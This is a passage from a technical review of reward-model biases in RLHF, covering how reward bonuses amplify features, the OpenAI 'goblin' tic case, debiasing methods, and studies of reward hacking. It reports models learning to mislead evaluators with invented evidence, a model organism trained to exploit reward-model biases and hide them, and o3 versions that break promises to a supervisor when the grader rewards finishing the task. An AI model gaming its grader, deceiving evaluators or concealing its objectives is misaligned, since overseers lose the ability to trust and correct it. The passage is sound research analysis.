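A feature that appears in 1 percent of responses has starting odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101. With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e⁵, about 148, so the odds rise to 1.50 and the feature ends up in 60 percent of responses. A feature with a starting probability of 10⁻¹² gets the same multiplier but stays negligible. The table adds two larger bonuses, close to those Wang and colleagues measured for "Hope this helps!" and for invented details.

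| Bonus δ | Multiplier, with β = 0.1 | Final share, starting from 1% | Final share, starting from 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 148 | 60% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.9 | 8,100 | 98.8% | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2.52 | 8.8 × 10¹⁰ | over 99.9% | 8% |

Only the ratio δ/β matters. With β = 1, a bonus of 0.5 would raise the 1 percent feature to just 1.6 percent.

The change can look sudden. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a rare behavior overtakes a common one only once its reward advantage, divided by β, makes up for its low starting probability. For the feature that starts at a probability of 10⁻¹², with β = 0.1, increasing the bonus from 2.3 to 3.2 raises the final share from 1 percent to 99 percent.

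The rule assumes that the feature adds the same bonus to every response. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the exact result, which replaces exp(δ/β) with the average of exp(r/β) among responses with the feature, divided by the same average among those without it. A few very high scores can dominate such an average. In an invented example, every response that corrects the user scores 1.0. Of the responses that agree with the user's mistake, 99 percent score 0.8 and 1 percent score 2.0. Agreement scores about 0.19 points lower on average, but with β = 0.1 the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 220. Someone who predicted the change from the average reward difference, which most bias studies measure, would have expected the odds to fall.

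These formulas describe an ideal end point that real training usually stops short of, but they can still predict which flaws will grow. *CriticHack* (2026) applied the formula to robots that stack cubes, using only the policy's behavior before training. In one arrangement where the formula predicted that the robot would stack the wrong object more often, training on a learned reward model raised the rate of that failure 68.8 percentage points more than training on the true reward did. With a reward that scored those failures below average, the formula no longer predicted growth, and the failures didn't increase.

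### Text that the policy never writes

The main reply to worries about odd scores, supported by the last column of the table, is that a policy learns from responses it writes itself. If a text has a probability of 10⁻¹², a training run that samples ten million responses has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it. Many of the strangest scores in earlier sections belong to text this unlikely, including code fragments offered as the greatest thing ever and words with Cyrillic letters mixed in.

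*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a search for token sequences that score highly with Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model. The best one scored 2.24, but its log-probability under the chatbot Llama 2 7B was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1 percent of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. That gain would outweigh the KL penalty only if β, the penalty's weight, were below about 0.002.

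*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, that wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable responses hardly change the result of training. This holds even if training takes every possible response into account, not just those the policy samples, because each response's influence on an update is proportional to its probability. The maximum probability for which this holds falls exponentially with the length of training.

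Best-of-n sampling can raise a feature's share of outputs by at most a factor of n, because it can return the feature only if at least one of the n responses has it. With 16 responses, a feature found in 1 percent of the model's responses can reach at most 15 percent of outputs, however large the bonus the reward model gives it.

However, a large enough bonus overcomes even a tiny starting probability, as the last row of the table shows. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not exponentially rare. A policy could then produce a few enormously overrated responses so rarely that the divergence stays near zero, yet reach an arbitrarily high average reward without becoming more useful. The two reward models they examined seem to have light tails, although one test was ambiguous. Their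 guarantee for light tails also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice.

The larger gap is that many irregularities concern ordinary text. Chatbots often use bold text, agree with users, sound confident and offer further help. The column that starts from 1 percent applies to these features.

### Low average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error or accuracy on a test set. Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low average error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed average error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a bad policy, and a KL penalty does not remove the problem. This happens because the average is measured on the responses in the data, while training moves the policy toward responses that the reward model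 overrates.

Suppose the feature found in 1 percent of the starting policy's responses makes a response one point worse, but the reward model adds 0.5 points for it, an error of 1.5 points. If every other score is exactly right, the average error over the starting policy's responses is only 0.015 points. After training to the optimum with β = 0.1, the feature appears in 60 percent of responses, and true quality has fallen by 0.59 points on average.

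A limit on KL divergence would not necessarily prevent this. Moving the feature from 1 to 60 percent adds only about 2.1 nats. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the useful amount of divergence grows with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.1, that comes to 9.2 nats. A limit loose enough to allow most of the available improvement would therefore also allow the habit.

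Experiments of this kind go back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022), which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. Gao and colleagues trained other reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimized policies against the trained models. As optimization continued, the trained models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Adding a KL penalty raised the trained model's score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

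Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows only with the square root of log M. With p = 0.1, going from 100,000 to a million comparisons would raise that gain by about 12 percent.

Both studies probably understate the effect of shared quirks. If the gold model and the trained model both favor bold text, a policy that puts everything in bold gets a higher gold score, so it appears to have improved. Only human judgments or some other independent check could reveal the mistake.

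### OpenAI's goblins

The clearest public case of a small scoring preference reaching users comes from OpenAI. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team investigating verbal tics to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which didn't look alarming at the time.

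It became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that the words were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Some of that was to be expected, since the personality's instructions asked for playful language.

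OpenAI then took responses from reinforcement learning and compared those that used these words with those that didn't, task by task. The comparison pointed to the reward for the Nerdy personality, which favored the creature words in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. This percentage shows the direction of the bonus but not its size, so we can't use it in the odds formula. OpenAI doesn't specify the grader, which could have been a reward model with a scoring head, an LLM judge with written instructions, or something else.

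OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The odds formula can't explain this because it treats every prompt separately, so a bonus on one prompt doesn't change the optimum for any other. But a real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so a style learned in one setting can appear in another.

Later training reused some of the model's own responses. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate given responses. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

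Reuse weakens the protection that a low starting probability gives. Each new round measures the KL divergence from a new starting model, which already has some of the habit. In the earlier example, with a multiplier of 148, a feature in 0.01 percent of responses would reach 1.5 percent after one full round. If the resulting model became the next starting point, a second round would raise it to 69 percent.

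OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction against using these words to its coding tool, Codex.

The account, published in April 2026, is coherent but was reconstructed after the fact. OpenAI doesn't report repeating the training with only this reward removed, so we don't know how much of the rise the reward caused. Mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped once the Nerdy personality was gone, but they would also have dropped if its instructions alone had produced most of them.

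### Persuasive wrong answers

Goblins are easier to spot than answers that have become more convincing without becoming more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training produces such answers.

In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. This task had two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and the other on human ratings of such arguments. In the second task, the model wrote programs, and the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose that rule because their evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own. The evaluators had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program, without knowing whether the model had written it before or after reinforcement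 learning.

Correctness barely changed, but people approved of the answers more often. The last two columns show the share of wrong answers that people accepted, for problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
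| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's invented evidence looked more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly more time on the later programs than the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless.

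Researchers who later reran the question-answering experiment traced much of the result to faults in the setup. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but during reinforcement learning the code cut the policy's input to 482 tokens, which left out the information needed to answer most questions. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story. Training in this setup could improve almost nothing except how convincing the arguments sounded. The rerun policy learned to give the same letter about 98 percent of the time and to argue for it.

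They then used a newer model that could fit the whole story, gave the story to the reward model too, and let the policy reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together. Next, they cut the policy's story short again and withheld it from the reward model, but kept the rest of the new setup. Accuracy was much lower, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text explains much of the lost accuracy, but the original decline must also have depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

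The original team replied that truncation is common in practice, and that withholding the story imitates people who have no time to check a long text. That fairly describes some human review, but the 2024 paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention these limits, which greatly affect how far the finding generalizes. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, still cites the result as real-world evidence that a flawed reward can push a policy abruptly into a worse style.

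The rerun covered one of the three settings and included no human evaluators, so it doesn't refute the finding that people accepted more wrong answers. Those people could read the story, though only for three minutes. The narrower conclusion that still holds is that a policy can learn to persuade when its grader can't check the facts. Many reward models can't check them when a prompt concerns something they know nothing about. The bonus of 2.52 points for invented details came from prompts of this kind, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such preferences may be one reason models become more convincing during training.

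### Biases that a model has only read about

In the cases so far, a policy had to produce a feature by chance before training could reinforce it. A language model might also learn about a bias from its training text. Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model to study this for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

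Training began with synthetic documents that described 52 made-up biases of reward models. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. Another was that they penalize advice to see a doctor in answers to health questions.

Next, the team sampled several responses to each prompt, often with instructions to exploit the biases, and counted how many each response exploited. They tuned the model to prefer the responses with the highest counts over those with the lowest, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The team left five biases out of this stage by filtering out every example in which one of them appeared or could have appeared.

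The model nevertheless exploited these five biases more often after DPO than before. It had apparently learned something like "do what reward models favor" and applied this to biases it knew only from the documents. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate the high-scoring responses, it exploited the rewarded biases more but these five less. They suspect that their filter missed some examples where one of the five could have appeared but didn't. Imitating those examples would teach the model not to exploit that bias, whereas DPO learns only from the contrast between two responses.

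This case is artificial because the documents named every bias and the instructions during sampling told Llama to maximize its reward. The experiment therefore shows that such a strategy can generalize, but not that it arises without help. Biases that Llama first encountered in a news article within the prompt had little effect. It followed them only slightly more often when the article attributed the preference to a reward model rather than to another source, such as a mathematician, and the difference could be due to chance.

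A behavior that the starting policy would almost never produce may still be reinforced if the model has learned that reward models favor it. For example, the starting policy would hardly ever put chocolate in onion soup. A model trained on text about a reward-model bias toward chocolate in recipes may connect that bias with reward and write such a recipe often enough for training to reinforce it. Many public papers now describe real reward-model biases, and later language models may well be trained on them.

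The team also trained the model to hide its behavior. Before this training, automated questioning often got it to mention reward-model biases, but afterwards it almost never did. It still exploited them as much as before. Methods that don't rely on the model's answers had more success. Sheshadri and colleagues found an autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited different biases, such as recommending movies or adding needless decimals. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. For a model trained on the same 52 biases, it found "Kotlin" and "chocolate", along with "AI", the theme that connects the biases.

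### Siding with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model a reward-seeker if it does what it expects its grader to reward rather than what its users or developers want. Reward-seekers are hard to detect because they behave the same as well-intentioned models whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

To separate them, the team at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not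 finish a coding task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended far more on what the documents said about the grader. The 87 percent is close to how often this version broke the promise before seeing any of the documents. The documents mainly made it honest when the grader rewarded honesty, even though leadership in that case wanted the task finished.

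The same trend appeared, more weakly, with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the balance changed comparatively little during training. The method also detected deliberate training in cheating. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after such training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, adds that another model, with weaker training of this kind, changed far less.

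These results come from an older model, without the safety training of a released chatbot, on coding tasks graded by what the documents describe as an automatic code checker. Nobody has yet shown the same for a reward model that scores conversation. If the same holds there, scoring irregularities become more serious as policies get better at predicting what their graders reward, because a policy would no longer need to find each irregularity by accident. A policy might also behave well in a safety test only because it predicts that the test rewards good behavior.

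### Cosmetic, or caught in testing?

Most of these irregularities may still matter little. The worst scores go to text that no policy writes. The habits that training does reinforce, such as using bold text or mentioning goblins, are mostly stylistic, and users and developers notice them. Developers also correct for the biases they know about. Chang and colleagues at Amazon subtracted points for length throughout the stage that used their reward model, and released a checkpoint from only the 29th iteration of that run. Shang and colleagues prove that some errors help. If a mediocre answer is much more common than an excellent one, a policy can get stuck on it, and a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score steers the policy away from it.

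This seems right about most of the irregularities in earlier sections, taken individually. It is less convincing as a general reassurance, because the goblins were relatively easy to detect. The word is rare, easy to count, and out of place in an answer about software. Even so, OpenAI took about four months from the first check to remove the reward, and by then the next model had the habit too. If a policy agreed with its users slightly too often, or occasionally added a plausible false detail, there would be no such word to count, and users might even rate it more highly.

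Testing the reward model alone is a poor safeguard. Fein and colleagues found that biases toward length, agreement and confidence persist in strong reward models years after researchers first described them. *RewardBench 2* describes high benchmark accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the reward models' accuracy with how much the language models improved, as measured by a separate reward model. A version of accuracy that ignores mistakes unlikely to do harm usually predicted the improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

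The outcome of training depends on the policy as well as the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow, however accurate the reward model is, if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes. The best reward model for one policy may therefore be a poor choice for another. The effect of a bias also depends on the policy. For example, a bonus for invented quotations has little effect on a policy that never invents any.

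Experiments that follow a known bias from a reward model into a policy could narrow the disagreement. Wang and colleagues measured their bonuses on one Skywork reward model but didn't train a policy against it. Chang and colleagues trained one against a closely related model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Scoring pairs with and without invented details would show whether this model also favors such details. Counting them in the policy's answers to questions about made-up events, before and after that training stage, would then show whether the policy had started inventing details more often.

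## Ways to make scores more consistent

Developers can retrain a reward model on examples that contradict an unwanted preference. They can also leave its weights unchanged and remove the preference when the model computes a score. Both approaches work to some extent, but they often make the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs and can create a new bias in the opposite direction.

### Training on paraphrases

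Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give two wordings of the same response the same score. Their model learns from numerical ratings rather than comparisons. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every response y in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated conversations, and then minimized

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here s is the rating, ỹ is the paraphrase and α is 10. The first term is the usual squared error, and the added term penalizes any gap between the model's scores for the original and the paraphrase. Suppose the rating is 3.0 and the model gives the original 3.1 and the paraphrase 2.6. The first term is 0.01 and the added term is 2.5, so training on this example works almost entirely to close the gap. The added term wouldn't work alone, because a model could bring it to zero by giving every text the same score.

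The table shows accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench, before and after the reWordBench transformations.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training, original inputs | Ordinary training, rewritten inputs | Paraphrase training, original inputs | Paraphrase training, rewritten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
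| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences, the drop in accuracy caused by rewriting the inputs shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But accuracy fell by 4.2 points on the original inputs and rose by 3.6 on the rewritten ones, so more than half of the improvement comes from doing worse on the originals. On the safety pairs, the model became more consistent but less accurate on both kinds of input. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the rewritten inputs because a model can do well on the originals by exploiting artifacts such as boxed answers. That is reasonable, but they don't show that accuracy fell because the model stopped exploiting artifacts.

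Training on paraphrases also helped with very different edits, such as typing errors and irrelevant added text. On Chat Hard, surprisingly, the drop caused by paraphrasing itself hardly changed (6.6 points before, 6.4 after), while the average drop from the other edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The two responses in a Chat Hard pair often differ only in a detail, so a paraphrase may sometimes erase the difference that made one of them better, which no training method could recover.

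More data alone doesn't explain the benefit. When Wu and colleagues instead added the paraphrases as extra examples with the same ratings, the drop on Chat Hard was 12.9 points.

They also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses and to fine-tune a language model on responses chosen this way. An LLM judge preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained reward model in every setting, in up to 59 percent of cases. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, so a comparison by human readers would be more convincing.

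### Training on targeted pairs

Training on paraphrases teaches a reward model what should not affect the score, but not what should. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Crome, that tries to teach both. A language model first lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model trains on the resulting pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

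For the features that should not matter, Srivastava and colleagues take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither is now a useful reply, so they label the pair a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss for a tied pair is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Many of the same answers appear in training both ranked under their own question and tied under another, so the model can't fit both cases without using the question. This may help with the weakness described earlier, where mathematics reward models ranked solutions fairly well without being given the problem.

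Crome doesn't require anyone to list the unwanted features in advance. The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of three reward models with ordinary training and with Crome. All were trained on UltraFeedback with the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Base model | Average | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% → 85.5% | 69.3% → 84.1% | 97.3% → 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7% → 80.8% | 68.0% → 78.9% | 97.2% → 96.9% |
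| Gemma 2 2B | 65.5% → 72.5% | 50.2% → 60.0% | 94.3% → 92.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly in all three models, and also in three others with a different design, which read both responses at once. Even small losses matter here, because these models mostly score chat.

Crome also did better on reWordBench, which Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct because it had not been released. With one Gemma-based model, it beat the baselines on 21 of 23 transformations. But its relative drop in accuracy from RewardBench to reWordBench was 19.8 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs. Most of its lead over RRM on rewritten inputs therefore comes from higher overall accuracy rather than lower sensitivity to rewriting. In best-of-32 sampling, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45 percent of the time and an ordinary reward model's choice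 22 percent of the time, and the rest were ties.

He and colleagues first use the explainer described earlier to find specific biases. They then take human-labeled pairs and have GPT-4o add a bias, such as padding or a more polished style, to only the rejected response. After checking that the preferred response is still better, they train the reward model further on these pairs.

In the earlier calculation for boxed answers, quality added a to the margin and the superficial feature added f. Here the rejected response has the feature, so the margin is a − f, and reducing f lowers the loss.

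Any further training might improve a reward model, so for comparison, He and colleagues also trained copies on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The first two tests in the table measure resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench measures general ability.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
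| | Ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Targeted pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Targeted pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Targeted pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced more than half of the improvement for every model. The targeted pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, except for the Skywork model, which hardly changed on either test. Skywork was initially the strongest of the three, so the method may help less with the models developers are most likely to use.

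Adversarial training automates the search for bad responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers train a second language model to write these responses, then add them to the training data as rejected responses. Nobody has to describe the bias, but something other than the reward model must establish that the responses are bad. The method can also only fix weaknesses that the second model finds.

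### Removing a direction

Retraining a large reward model is expensive, and every new bias may require another round. Fein and colleagues instead change the hidden state just before the head computes the score. They collect texts with and without an attribute, such as hedging, and average the final hidden states of each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p:

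p = (mean h with the attribute − mean h without it) / length of that difference

They then subtract the part of each hidden state that lies along p:

h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p

The strength α is normally 1, which removes that part completely. Putting h′ into the formula for the score gives

new score = old score − α · (p · h) · (w · p)

Suppose an invented network has hidden states of two numbers, with w = (2, −1), h = (3, 1), p = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. The old score is w · h + b = 5. Since p · h = 2.6 and w · p = 0.4, the correction subtracts 2.6 × 0.4 = 1.04, giving a new score of 3.96. At full strength, this is the same as replacing the head's weights w with w − (w · p)p. The correction therefore adds almost no computation to scoring, and developers can undo it at any time.

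Fein and colleagues applied this to the five reward models that they had tested for several biases.

### Length, and correcting too far

Early reward models often favored long answers, and developers have spent years training this preference out. Fein and colleagues tested the results of that training on grade-school math problems. Each problem had a short correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer of similar length (184 words), and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A model that scores answers only on correctness should rank the short and the long correct answer above the wrong one equally often. The table shows how often each model ranked each correct answer above the wrong one, before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

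| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, has the classic length bias. It can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when they are equally long, so its 83.7 percent accuracy came from length alone. Removing the length direction reduces its accuracy to chance.

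The four newer models were trained on data meant to remove the preference for long answers, and they now often rank a short wrong answer above a long right one. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked the wrong answer higher in 44 percent of these cases, compared with 19 percent when both answers were short. Removing the direction recovered most of the lost accuracy for three of the models but little for Skywork-Llama-8B. Some of the remaining gap could be justified, since the eight-billion-parameter model that padded the answers may have introduced mistakes.

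On RewardBench 2, however, all four newer models still gave longer responses higher scores on average, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer responses may be better on this benchmark, and pooling different prompts distorts such correlations. But a developer who saw only these figures might conclude that the models still favored length too much and correct them further, which would make the math results worse.

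An earlier correction for length shows the same danger. It fits a curve relating length to score across all prompts and subtracts the curve from the scores. On 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts, it reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n sampling compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B went from +0.09 to −0.23, a stronger bias in the other direction.

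Fein and colleagues' own method did better within prompts, reducing the average strength of the correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. For this test they had to compute new directions from responses to similar prompts, because the choice of texts affects how well the correction works on open-ended requests. After adjusting for length, the responses selected with the correction won more often than the original selections for four of the five reward models, but only 46 percent of the time for AllenAI-Llama-8B. On math problems, average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points, while none of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points.

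### Hedging, stated confidence and answer order

The clearest success was with hedging. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" had lowered the five models' accuracy by between 9 and 31 points. After Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction, the phrase lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in three models and slightly raised it in the other two.

The correction is an improvement only if it rewards doubt selectively. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer at least 87 percent of the time on every dataset, whether or not it could answer the question. Afterwards, it did so 59 to 74 percent of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 23 to 51 percent of the time on the others, so the remaining preference depends on whether the model ranks the answers correctly. The correction also shifted scores toward uncertainty in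 ordinary responses. In 257 cases where it changed which RewardBench 2 response came first, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the new winners at 3.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.4 for the old ones.

The effect of stated confidence on scores was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues removed one direction for each confidence level, at several strengths. The table shows how each removal changed the rank correlation between the confidence level a model favored and whether it ranked the answer correctly.

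| Reward model | Unchanged | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Applying the correction at full strength doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models. Those two already used confidence ratings sensibly, and the correction removed this useful behavior along with the bias. A developer therefore needs labeled examples to choose the strength for each model.

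Fein and colleagues tested the effect of answer order by ending the user's message with a sentence listing four possible answers and moving the correct one from first place to last. On math problems, this changed Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 24 points, and removing a direction for position reduced the gap only to 19. The same removal reduced DeBERTa's gap from 37 points to 9. On questions from other subjects, the gaps were mostly below 10 points, and for Skywork-Llama-8B they were 3 points or less. DeBERTa favored the last answer, while the other models tended to favor the first.

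None of these corrections lowered general accuracy much. The five models averaged 70.1 percent on RewardBench 2 before the corrections and between 69.3 and 70.1 percent afterwards. Fein and colleagues accepted any loss under five points, which is generous, since the top five models on that ranking are about five points apart. But the largest loss for any of the four newer models was about two points.

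Combining the corrections also shrank the margins between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, which accuracy doesn't measure. Skywork-Qwen-8B's average margin on RewardBench 2 fell from 10.7 to 5.5, which the researchers see as a sign that the corrections removed inflated rewards. Smaller margins also affect reinforcement learning, because halving every margin has the same effect as doubling β, the weight of the KL penalty. A policy trained with the old β would therefore move less from its starting point, so it would show fewer unwanted behaviors but also improve less. Comparing it with the uncorrected model would be misleading unless the developers adjusted β.

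### Agreement with the user

The same method failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues computed a direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user's suggestion. Removing it usually made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but it also made them follow right ones less often. On BigBench questions that Skywork-Qwen-8B had ranked correctly, a wrong suggestion changed its choice 36.5 percent of the time before the removal and 16.0 percent after. On questions it had got wrong, a right suggestion corrected it 57.0 percent of the time before and 16.8 percent after. On math problems, the removal made AllenAI-Llama-8B follow wrong suggestions more often, with the rate rising from 75.6 to 88.7 percent.

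A reward model should give agreement a high score when the user is right, but a single direction for agreement can't distinguish those cases from ones where the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the final hidden states to separate agreement with correct suggestions from agreement with wrong ones. It reached between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For length, the same kind of classifier reached at least 0.99 in the four newer models.

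### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. Suppose each model's score is the true quality plus a shared bias plus an error of its own. If the individual errors are independent, averaging four models halves their typical size but leaves the shared bias unchanged. Models trained on the same data will mostly share a bias toward bold text or confident wording, and models built from the same base model may also share its biases.

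*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) includes an ensemble among its baselines. Compared with a single ordinary model, the ensemble raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 0.7 to 2.1 points in three of four setups and lowered it by 1.2 points in the fourth. It also requires training and running several models.

Duan and colleagues' own design uses a single model that converts the hidden state into a list of non-negative factors, multiplies each by a non-negative weight, and adds up the results. Both the factors and the weights are probability distributions rather than fixed numbers. A penalty during training pushes most of them toward zero, to keep only the factors that the preference data clearly support.

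They tested it on pairs in which the rejected response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.488 for an ordinary model and 0.123 for theirs, although theirs was given no explicit information about length. The models in this test had only about two billion parameters. When Duan and colleagues applied the design to a strong eight-billion-parameter Skywork model, accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 93.1 to 93.6 percent.

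Penalizing a reward model for using many factors doesn't ensure that the remaining factors are good grounds for a score. If every correct solution in the training data has its answer in a box, a single factor that detects boxes predicts the labels perfectly, and the penalty doesn't favor replacing it with the many factors needed to check the mathematics. The method should work best on features that predict the labels only weakly.

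### When the bias moves elsewhere

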